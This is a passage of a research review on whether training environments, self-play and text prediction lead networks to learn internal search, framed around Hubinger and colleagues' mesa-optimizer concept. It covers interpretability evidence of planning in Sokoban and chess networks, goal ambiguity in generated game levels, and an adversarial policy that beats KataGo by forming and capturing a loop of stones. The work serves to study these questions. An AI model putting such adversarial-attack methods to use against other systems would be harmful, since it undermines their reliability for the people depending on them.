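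Potts's argument is weaker evidence for learning than Stephens's theory because a climate cycle lasting tens of thousands of years spans more than a thousand human generations, enough time for populations to adapt genetically. His argument works best if the swings were large enough to eliminate specialists before they could adapt. Even then, the survivors might have succeeded because they ate a varied diet or tolerated heat and cold, neither of which requires a better brain.

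### Learning without planning

The budget model and Stephens's theory have much the same structure. N in the model corresponds to change between generations in the theory. The model's assumption that a good policy takes much less computation to find once the network knows which instance it faces corresponds to regularity within a lifetime. In both, fixed responses do better when a few of them cover nearly every case.

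However, a base optimizer spends f(x) only once, during training, whereas each animal that learns uses time and energy to do so. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* reports that flies selected to tolerate poor nutrition as larvae, or to age more slowly, became worse at learning. Training a network of fixed size involves no comparable trade-off, so it could favour flexibility in conditions where natural selection would not.

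More importantly, Stephens's theory is about learning, whereas the budget model is about search. An animal learns when experience changes its later behaviour, even if it never compares possible actions in advance. Kozielska and Weissing's foragers learned by adjusting four connections in proportion to the gap between predicted and actual food quality. They picked the best of five items at each step, but the simulation's code made that comparison, so it did not have to evolve. The foragers also did not look beyond the next item. In Lange and Sprekeler's learning networks, the internal state settled into one of two patterns, depending on which option had turned out better. That is enough to learn which option to choose without predicting the results of a sequence of actions.

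Planning can also occur without learning. A chess program with hand-written tree search can handle a position it has never seen, even if it never learns from experience. Some learning brings an animal closer to planning. Bergman and Feldman describe an approach in which learning means building a representation of the environment and using it to predict future states. An animal with such a representation could make the predictions that a search needs, but it would still have to use them to compare actions.

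The evidence from flies and simulations therefore supports the claim that variety favours some way of adjusting to the present situation, which may or may not be search. This claim is broader than the one Hubinger and colleagues make. Which kind of adjustment variety favours probably depends on how much harm a mistake does. If an agent can try an option without much harm and then try again, simple learning may be enough. If the first wrong move ends the episode, the agent can't learn by trial and error within it, so it has to recognise the situation as similar to an earlier one or predict the consequences before it acts.

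## Generated environments in place of a changing habitat

Procedural generation is the usual way to give an AI agent something like a variable habitat. The developer writes a program that makes levels instead of drawing them by hand. The program uses a number called a seed to set how long the level is, where the walls go and where each enemy starts. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed gives a new one, so the developer can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others.

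In most games, the generator changes the layout but keeps the controls, physics and goal the same, much as fruit in Milton's forest appears in different places but is always food. In the budget model of Hubinger and colleagues, these conditions favour search the most.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin gives the only reward. The OpenAI team trained separate agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, whatever the size of its set, and then played levels it had never seen. With the better of two standard network designs, the agents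 solved these percentages of levels:

| Levels in the training set | Solved in training set | Solved among new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agent trained on 100 levels had largely memorised them, a failure known as overfitting. Mazes were harder. The agent saw only a 9-by-9 patch around itself, in mazes up to 25 squares wide. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those but 68% of new ones. The gap closed only when it trained on around 128,000 mazes.

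With the training set fixed at 500 CoinRun levels, occasionally replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one also improved its results on new levels, as did penalizing large parameter values.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 16 generated games, called Procgen. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. The team also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, much as researchers had long trained agents on Atari games. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the order was shuffled. The team concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

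Variety also helped agents learn the training levels themselves, with scores on those levels rising in many of the games once the set passed a certain size. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to a natural curriculum, in which agents learn skills on the easy levels in a large set and carry them over to hard ones. When they trained agents on a single hard level in eight of the games, the average return was zero after 200 million steps, because an agent acting at random almost never reached a reward. A varied environment can therefore make a skill useful and also let agents reach it through small improvements.

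### When many levels amount to one task

In the budget model, N counts the instances that need different policies, so the number of levels is a poor estimate of it. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so running right and jumping over obstacles solves nearly every level. N is therefore much closer to 1 than to 16,000. The agent needed thousands of levels because memorising layouts works well on a small set, and the shared policy becomes easier to learn than the layouts only when the set is large.

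Because the coin's position is constant, the training reward also doesn't show what the agent learned to pursue. An agent that heads for the right-hand wall earns the same reward in training as one that looks for coins. The same ambiguity arises in Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical example of red doors.

Procgen has a similar limitation by design. Cobbe and colleagues built the games so that success depends mainly on recognising objects and making the right low-level movements. They also limited the need for memory, and networks with memory did about as well as networks without it. Hubinger and colleagues expected networks with memory to be more likely to learn search, so networks probably benefit little from search in Procgen's default form. A few of the games come closer to requiring search, such as Heist, where the player has to collect coloured keys in a maze to open the locks in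 front of a gem. Even there, a good score on new levels doesn't show whether a network compares routes or has learned good local habits.

The person who writes a generator decides how much its environments vary. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated game levels and then tested them on levels designed by people. For some games, the agents handled new levels from the same generator, but their success on the human-designed levels depended heavily on how the generator worked. An agent adapts to the range of conditions its generator produces, and that range can be narrow even when the number of levels is enormous.

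### POET: environments that develop alongside agents

A generator that samples at random produces many levels that are too easy or too hard for agents to learn from. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) instead generated environments in response to the agents. Its agents controlled a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, crossing obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground.

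POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent. Once an agent does well enough on its course, the algorithm copies the course with small random changes, such as a wider gap or a higher stump. It keeps a new course only if that agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as solving a course, and it gives priority to courses unlike the ones it already has. Each agent keeps training on its own course. At intervals, POET also tests every agent on the other courses, and if one does better than a course's own agent, a copy of it replaces that agent. POET keeps at most 20 courses and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

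Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, using the same optimiser. On three of these courses, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. A ready-made curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty towards a target course worked fairly well for the easier targets but failed on the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET used.

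The transfers between courses were essential. In one run, the agent on the flat course walked in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it learned to stand up and jump. POET later copied that agent back to the flat course, where it reached 349 points after further training, compared with 309 for the crouching agent given the same amount of training. With all transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses in its most difficult category.

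The experiment supports the idea that varied conditions can lead to skills that direct training misses. It provides much less evidence about internal search. Each POET agent specialises in one course, so courses vary across the population and along an agent's ancestry, but a single agent may face very little variety. This is closer to species adapting to separate niches than to Potts's generalists. The controllers also had only about 2,800 parameters and no memory, which limits their capacity to compare plans.

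### XLand: worlds, games and other players

DeepMind trained one agent to handle many kinds of task in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes each XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of co-players, so researchers can separate the physical variety from the social variety.

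| Part of the task | What changes | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| World | Terrain, starting positions of objects and players, each player's gadget | Ecological |
| Game | The goal of each player | Ecological if the goal concerns only objects; social if players' goals conflict or require help |
| Co-players | The policies that control the other players | Social |

Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ possible terrains on a 9-by-9 grid, and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A goal is a logical combination of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while a yellow one is nearby, or seeing an opponent who can't see you. Unlike in CoinRun, the agent can't succeed with one fixed aim, because the same room requires different behaviour when the goal changes.

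The researchers also filtered the tasks. A task entered training only if the agent rarely scored highly on it but did reliably better than a policy that acted at random, and if the random policy scored poorly. They trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The final agent earned some reward on every solvable test task, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had never played in training.

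In XLand, performance fell by about 65% without the task filter, about 30% without a particular attention design, and about 20% without a method that trains a population of agents and copies the better ones. None of these tests removed the other players while keeping the varied worlds. The filter also changed both ecological and social pressure, since from the third generation it steered agents towards stronger opponents and more competitive games. XLand's success therefore can't be credited to its worlds alone.

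Some of the agent's behaviour looks like planning. In one test, the target stood on a ledge with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with its gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or may have had a habit of moving objects around when stuck. In another test, the agent dropped one way of meeting its goal when it saw an easier one. The network's design accounts for much of this behaviour. The developers built in an attention module that estimates the value of each option and switches to a better one, so training did not have to produce this comparison.

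### Rules that the agent has to discover

The successor, XLand 2.0, varies the rules of the world as well. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, adds "production rules", which replace objects that meet a condition with other objects. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn into a purple cube. The task can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to find them by experiment.

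Each episode consists of one to six trials of the same task. The world resets after every trial, but the agent's memory lasts until the episode ends. The rules differ between episodes and stay constant within one, which is the condition under which Stephens expected learning to be advantageous. In CoinRun, by contrast, the layout in front of the agent was the only thing it could learn during an episode that would help it later.

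The agent, AdA, improved with extra trials on more than 80% of unseen tasks. On 30 tasks that people had designed, it improved about as quickly as human players did, though the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. It failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. AdA would have had little training on this because the situation hardly ever arises in XLand.

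The main version of AdA trained entirely without other players, which makes it the best evidence from the XLand work that physical variety is enough to produce rapid adaptation. A separate version also trained on cooperative two-player tasks, and pairs of these agents learned to divide the work. But this version was larger and trained for a different length of time, and the team warns against comparing results across its experiments, so it's unclear what the second player added.

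The number of tasks also mattered. The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks with a pool of 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher after training on the larger pool, and bigger networks gained more from it, which the team took as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool. Task complexity had a separate effect, since increasing network size helped less with the simpler of two equally large pools.

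The team describes an agent that explores by trying combinations of objects, remembers which one worked and repeats it more efficiently. This is learning, which doesn't require search. The training method also included a component that predicted rewards and actions four steps ahead, so if AdA does contain some model of what its actions will lead to, the developers' design partly explains it.

### Environments as a bottleneck

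Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe a growing agreement among reinforcement learning researchers that an agent's intelligence is only as general as its environment requires. On that view, the choice of training environments limits progress as much as the learning algorithm does.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, developed a more precise version in a 2020 essay, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. He asks how much better a generally intelligent system would do in a given environment than a narrower system, and how easily training could produce the general system through small improvements. His easy paths hypothesis is that many environments give general intelligence a large advantage and let training reach it easily. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and even a large collection of varied tasks may not be one. Developers with a capable network and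 plenty of computing power could then still fail to build a general system because they lack the right environment.

General intelligence would bring almost no advantage in CoinRun, because a simple policy already solves about 98% of levels. Each of POET's hard courses had a good solution, but an agent that trained on the course from the start got stuck standing in front of a gap. Neither case settles which hypothesis is right about general intelligence, since walking and jumping are a long way from it. But they suggest that how strongly environments push towards search depends less on their number than on what a fixed policy can already achieve and whether intermediate skills are rewarded along the way.

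### Planning inside agents that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. Like CoinRun levels, generated Sokoban levels all share the same rules and goal. But a short list of reactions can't solve them, and a mistake can be permanent, so trial and error within the episode is a poor strategy.

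In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this game without giving them a planner or a model of the rules. "Model-free" means that the agent learns only from the rewards its actions bring. Their network, DRC, keeps an internal memory laid out as a grid like the board and passes information through its layers several times before each move. It has no other special structure for planning.

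The 2019 evidence for search was behavioural. The agent solved unfamiliar levels, and solved more of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move. Waiting gives a search time to go further but shouldn't improve a stored reaction. This evidence is indirect, because the extra steps might only have given the network time to finish processing the board.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended the work in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles in difficult positions, which gave it extra computation before it pushed a box. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict the agent's future moves, and changing the internal state along the directions the probes had found changed what the agent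 did next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in the same kind of network. Their method had three parts:

1. They probed the network for concepts that a planner would need, such as the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a particular square.
2. They followed how the plan formed inside the network as it computed.
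3. They altered the plan and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

The interventions matter because a probe can pick up information that is present in a network but plays no part in its decisions. Intervening showed that the plans affected what the agent did. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans appeared in training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation, which makes it more plausible that the earlier behavioural test was measuring planning.

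The process strongly resembled a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Many parts of the search ran in parallel. This network is a much better candidate for internal search than anything in Procgen, POET or XLand. Bush and colleagues describe their finding as the first mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence from a network's internal workings, that model-free agents can learn to plan.

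Results from one game support only limited conclusions. The comparison with bidirectional search rests on a qualitative analysis of the learned algorithm. The architecture also suited the task, since its grid-shaped memory matches the board and its repeated passes allow time for a search to run. A network without those features might learn something else from the same levels. Finding a plan that controls behaviour also doesn't establish what objective, if any, the network uses to choose between plans, so it is only part of the evidence needed to call the network a mesa-optimizer.

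The result is also evidence against Byrnes's expectation that developers who want search will have to write it themselves, at least for small puzzles. Gradient descent produced something very like search on its own. The result doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim about efficiency, because an ordinary Sokoban program could run the same search in far fewer operations.

### Task generators for language models

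By 2025, researchers were using the same approach to train language models, with problems in place of rooms. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski et al., 2025) supplies more than 100 generators for puzzles in areas such as algebra, logic and games. Each generator comes with a program that checks answers and can supply the reward, and the developer can adjust the difficulty. As with CoinRun, the supply of problems is practically endless, but two problems from one generator may need the same method. Using many generators adds the kind of variety that matters in the budget model, provided their problems call for different methods.

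*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) also automates the choice of problems. One language model both proposes small programming tasks and solves them, and a program interpreter checks the results. The model earns a reward for proposing tasks that it can solve only some of the time, which is close to POET's rule of keeping courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. Because the generator also learns, the difficulty comes from a partner that changes with the agent, and the pressure is no longer purely ecological.

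These systems differ from the earlier agents in two ways that affect the search question. Most language models start with a great deal of knowledge from text, which Byrnes expected to reduce the reward for working things out afresh. They can also write out intermediate steps before answering. A model that tries an approach in writing, finds an error and starts again is searching in a sense, and a developer can read that part of the search. The Sokoban agents had nowhere to write, so any comparison of moves had to happen inside the network. A higher score on generated problems could come from better internal search, better written search or a larger stock of methods, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

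## Opponents that learn: self-play and populations

An agent that can run right and jump over obstacles has little left to learn from another CoinRun level. An opponent that learns can make a solved problem hard again without a developer designing a new one. Once the agent finds a winning strategy, training pushes the opponent to counter it, so the agent has to find another.

### Arms races and autocurricula

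Biologists call this escalation an arms race. Faster cheetahs catch more prey, so selection favours faster gazelles, and then it favours faster cheetahs in turn. Humphrey's ratchet is an arms race within one species, with cleverness in place of speed. An arms race strengthens whatever trait decides the contest, so it improves reasoning only where reasoning is that trait.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* and coined the term autocurriculum for the resulting sequence of challenges. They illustrate it with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns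 this into real Go, which people have studied for millennia.

The autocurriculum is also meant to explain how a learner comes to do things it would almost never try by chance. POET's walkers, when trained directly on a hard course, stood still in front of a gap. Because the gap never changed, standing still remained their safest option. In a contest, that habit would work only until the opponent learned to exploit it. The agent would then move towards other behaviour just by following its reward, which Leibo and colleagues call exploration by exploitation.

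Leibo and colleagues extend the argument to cooperation. Herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, until the pasture fails. Punishing those who overgraze can solve the problem, but each herder would rather leave the punishing to others, so the solution creates a new dilemma. The researchers suggest that such sequences of dilemmas can grow steadily more complex.

They treat genetic evolution, reinforcement learning and cultural change as versions of one process running at different speeds, which skips over some differences between selection and gradient descent. In the theories of human evolution they cite, the arms race enlarges the brain until anatomy prevents further growth, whereas self-play does not change a network's size.

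### The case that intelligence needs other agents

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader case, starting from the supply of data. A model that learns from a fixed dataset is limited to the relationships in it. The paper's example is a system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped give rise to quantum physics. That system could not have predicted the result.

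Reinforcement learning agents generate their own data, but in a small, unchanging world they settle into repeating the same actions and stop producing new data. Other agents keep changing the world and can also serve as opponents of suitable strength. A beginner who trains only against a grandmaster never wins and so gets no useful signal, but would win about half the time against another beginner.

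Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that lasting relationships create problems that anonymous competition does not. Reciprocity creates opportunities to cheat, which favours the ability to detect cheats, and this in turn favours subtler cheating.

They also describe ways in which group life can work against intelligence. Where innovation takes a lot of effort, copying others may be more beneficial, and then fewer individuals innovate. In the most tightly integrated groups, members specialise and often become simpler. Some insect societies have castes with reduced brains, and among social mammals, brain size tends to fall as group members become more closely related and divide up their work. Social pressure therefore does not always favour larger brains, which matters when applying the social brain hypothesis to AI.

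The article argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. Its conclusion, that understanding intelligence "demands a multi-agent context", is stronger than its evidence. DeepMind's AdA adapted quickly to unfamiliar tasks after training without other players. Rapid adaptation is much less than the compounding innovation that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues have in mind, in which each discovery makes further ones possible, but they acknowledge that current multi-agent methods do not achieve that either.

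### How self-play can go round in circles

Plain self-play always uses the agent's latest version as the opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this works well in some games. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. In chess, the standard Elo system gives each player v a rating f(v) and estimates the probability that v beats w as

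1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant. The curve is steepest when the players are equal. When an agent already wins 99% of its games, the curve is about 25 times flatter, so the agent learns very little from getting slightly better. Self-play keeps the opponents close to equal.

This assumes that an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always plays rock loses to a new version that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to rock. Every version beats the one before, but after three steps training is back where it began. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the underlying problem as forgetting, because the agent can no longer beat opponents it used to beat.

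Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player, zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which v beats w, negative if v loses. The transitive part of φ is a difference in ratings, f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out across all possible opponents.

Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a cyclic component favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 3 points each.

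| Match | From ratings | From the cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +3 | A wins by 4 |
| B against C | +1 | +3 | B wins by 4 |
| A against C | +2 | −3 | C wins by 1 |

A is the best agent on average, but self-play that starts at B moves to A, then to C, which beats A, and then back to B. If the cycle were worth only 1 point, A would beat both of the others and self-play would stop at A. Self-play fails here because the cycle outweighs the difference in skill.

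### Training against past copies

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent learns the best reply to an even mixture of all its earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if the history contains one rock and one paper, paper is again the best reply because it beats rock and draws with itself. As paper becomes more common in the history, scissors becomes the best reply, and later rock does. The proportions in the history gradually approach one third each. This equal mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

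Keeping old copies prevents forgetting, but it does not guarantee a useful variety of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues tried a method that trains each strong member of a population against the opponents it already beats or draws with. Training against the opponents it loses to can make the population less varied. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, and the population loses one of its distinct strategies.

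They tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player spreads ten coins over three areas, wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent, and wins the game by winning more areas. Their method did best, and plain self-play did worst. But when they kept every agent that self-play had produced instead of only the last one, that collection slightly outperformed two of the three population methods, so the final agent had apparently lost abilities that its predecessors had.

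### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind built a much larger population to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. The company found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the alternative, a league of twelve learning agents with different roles.

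| Type of agent | Number | Trains against | Restarts from the initial agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents, all past players, and old opponents that they can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents, including past copies when the current ones are too strong | Whenever a copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | Sometimes |

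The system regularly froze copies of these agents and added them to the league as permanent opponents, and after 44 days there were almost 900 of them. Main exploiters do not need to be good all-round players. DeepMind compares them to friends who help somebody improve by practising strategies that expose that person's flaws.

The league chose each agent's opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of winning and p controls how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. With p = 1, an agent that beats three opponents 95%, 50% and 20% of the time plays them in about 4%, 37% and 59% of its games. Sampling past opponents evenly would waste many games on players the agent always beats.

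The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The main exploiters performed worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. The equilibrium over the whole league put most of its weight on recent players, a sign that training was not cycling through the same strategies. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but they forgot more. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a separate analysis of 888 agents from the league, found that many of the specialised exploiters formed their own cluster.

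Each agent in the AlphaStar league first learned to imitate people from a dataset of 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues found this data critical. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly, so training steers it back to ground units before it becomes competent with aircraft. Human players had already overcome many such obstacles. The AlphaStar results therefore show what a population of learners can do with a large stock of human strategies, and give less support to the idea that competition generates those strategies by itself.

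AlphaStar has a memory and no hand-written search, and Hubinger and colleagues would expect both conditions to make learned search more likely. But the tests measured how well it played, and a high rating does not show whether it compares plans internally.

### Why real games look like spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of strategies at each skill level that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because many styles of play counter each other. The top is narrow because results between the strongest players depend mostly on skill.

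"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies at middle skill levels that beat one another in cycles. In Go, each player could use the early moves as a code, placing stones on one half of the board in an order that spells out an identifying number. Each strategy would then look up its opponent's number in a fixed table that lists whether to win or lose, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this, since these strategies often lose on purpose, but a training method that tried to work through every cycle would never finish.

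Czarnecki and colleagues tested this account on simpler games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, by sampling about 1,000 agents of different strengths for each game. They simulated a learning process that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with an agent that beat the whole population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment.

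A learner that starts at a higher skill level, through imitation or built-in search, faces fewer cycles and can train against a simpler population. This helps explain why plain self-play has worked well in chess and Go, where the programs also used tree search. The variety of opposing styles also shrinks as players improve, which is a drawback for autocurricula.

### Endpoints and blind spots in Go

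In a game with a finite number of strategies, the autocurriculum eventually stops, because once both players reach an equilibrium, neither has a reason to change. In tic-tac-toe this happens almost immediately. Leibo and colleagues accept this for small games, but they think self-play in games as large as chess or Go seems to keep producing new ideas. Their evidence includes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that rediscovered several standard sequences from human Go and later dropped some of them for new variations.

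Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more pessimistic. They use the spinning-top result to argue that competition between two players eventually stops producing new experience, and that compounding innovation seems possible only in other kinds of game. One possible candidate is hide-and-seek between teams, where players have moved through several stages of strategy and counter-strategy.

Go programs show that self-play can leave parts of a large game poorly explored. KataGo, one of the strongest, learned mainly from games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacker specifically to defeat it. The attacker steers the game towards a position in which KataGo's stones form a closed loop, then surrounds and captures them. It won even when KataGo used up to ten million visits (steps of tree search) per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned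 the method and, without computer help, convincingly beat various superhuman programs.

People can handle these positions easily, so the weakness does not come from the difficulty of top-level Go. Self-play probably produced too few such loops for the network to learn to evaluate them. Tree search did not fix the weakness, because the network guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches. A search inside a network could likewise look many moves ahead and still choose badly if it evaluated the outcomes wrongly.

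KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted their attacker to a version from December 2023, and it won 65% of games against that version at 4,096 visits per move. After the developers added positions from that attacker too, the researchers trained another one, which captured a larger, oblong loop and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.

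The later attackers won less often than the original attacker had against an undefended program, so the extra training made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. Each repair seemed to protect mainly against attacks already found. These results date from 2024 and may not describe current versions, but they show that an agent can improve through self-play for a very long time and still miss a strategy that a person can learn. AlphaStar's exploiters look for this kind of gap, but its evaluation used anonymous matches and did not measure how well people could exploit it through repeated play.

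### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Chess offers more direct evidence about internal search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the tree search that the full program uses. The network alone picks a move in a single pass. They chose puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, to avoid positions that simple pattern recognition could solve.

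Researchers replaced part of a chess-playing network's internal activity with activity from a slightly altered position and measured how much its choice of move suffered. Information stored at the destination square of the move the network would make on its following turn was unusually important. Some components also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network favored a single line of play, a probe could predict its best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

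The interventions show that the network uses information about future moves to choose the present one, which supports Hubinger and colleagues' guess about chess networks. They do not establish that it performs tree search, since it could look ahead along one promising line without comparing many branches. The team did not find a general search procedure.

It is also unclear how much of the look-ahead came from playing against an improving opponent. For each training position, an explicit search program explored possible continuations, and Leela's network learned to predict the moves that the search preferred. Gradient descent therefore trained the network to reproduce the results of a search in a single pass, which creates strong pressure toward look-ahead even without a rival. The Sokoban agents learned to plan without such targets or an opponent, so they are better evidence that search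 can emerge from reward alone. The chess network shows that a network trained on a program's search results can learn to do something similar itself.

### Self-play for language models

Since 2024, researchers have also used games to train language models. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays multi-turn, text-based, zero-sum games against continually improving versions of itself. The game's result determines the reward, so nobody has to write problems and answers. The training method scores each move relative to what a player in the same role would normally achieve, which helps keep learning stable when two players train together.

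*SPIRAL* reports that skills learned in the games transferred to reasoning problems outside the games, that different games developed complementary strengths, and that even a model already trained on reasoning problems improved further. If this holds up, playing against a learning opponent can improve abilities that are not obviously related to competition.

*Stratagem* (2026) is more cautious about this transfer. It argues that ordinary self-play tends to teach rules of thumb for a particular game, because the only reward comes at the end and does not distinguish generally useful reasoning from a trick. It names two barriers, domain specificity and contextual stasis. To address them, the method gives extra reinforcement to games in which the model's reasoning is adaptive and does not depend on the particular game. This adds a judgement about what good reasoning looks like, which a pure autocurriculum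 is supposed to make unnecessary.

The disagreement resembles the problem of counting levels in CoinRun. An improving opponent produces endless new matches, but the same habits may work in all of them. *GameSmith* (October 2026) combines self-play with synthesised games, so both the rules and the opponent can vary.

Training a model on its own output can also harm it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that doing this carelessly tends to remove rare material, so each generation learns from a narrower range of text than the last. Games offer some protection, because the rules decide who wins and a model cannot succeed just by repeating what is already typical of it. But two copies of a model can still settle into the same narrow style of play, which is why AlphaStar's training kept a penalty for straying too far from human play.

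Training with co-players can involve cooperation as well as competition. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point to a system that combined self-play with a language model and reached human-level performance in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before they move. Players have to work out what others intend and persuade them to cooperate, which is much closer to the life of Humphrey's apes than a two-player game is. The system's negotiating skill did not come from self-play alone, because its language model had already learned from human-written text.

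## Predicting text written by people

Before the *Diplomacy* system negotiated with anyone, its developers trained its language model to predict human writing. Predicting what people write when they bargain with or deceive one another may require some representation of what they want and believe. Training on text could therefore place many of the demands of social life on a language model without it interacting with anyone.

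### Why predicting people might involve search

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could reuse its machinery for modelling people. The suggestion depends on the fact that people often choose by comparing the likely results of several actions. A network that predicts their choices has to arrive at the same ones, and one way to do so is to make a similar comparison.

They also suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for preferring one decision to another. The network would then work like a decision-maker itself, instead of containing a model of one.

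A network that predicts a person's text by searching for what would serve that person's objective switches to another objective for the next person. This kind of search would not be enough to make the network a mesa-optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns the whole network. A network that itself worked like a decision-maker would meet the definition, but a single set of motives seems a poor way to predict millions of writers who want different things.

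### One line of a negotiation

Suppose a text records a negotiation over a used van. The seller asks for £10,000, and the buyer offers £7,000 and writes that she can't go any higher. Earlier, the seller mentioned that he needs his parking space back by Friday. The network has to predict whether he accepts.

In an invented example, half of all sellers are in a hurry and half are patient. Hurried sellers mention a deadline 60% of the time and patient ones 10% of the time, so a seller who mentions one is hurried with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If hurried sellers accept an offer 70% of the time and patient ones 5% of the time, a seller who mentions a deadline has about a 61% chance of accepting. A network that ignored the remark would predict 37.5%. Across sales where the seller mentions a deadline, using the remark lowers the average loss from about 0.78 to 0.67. Next-token training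 can therefore reward a network for inferring a motive that nobody has labelled.

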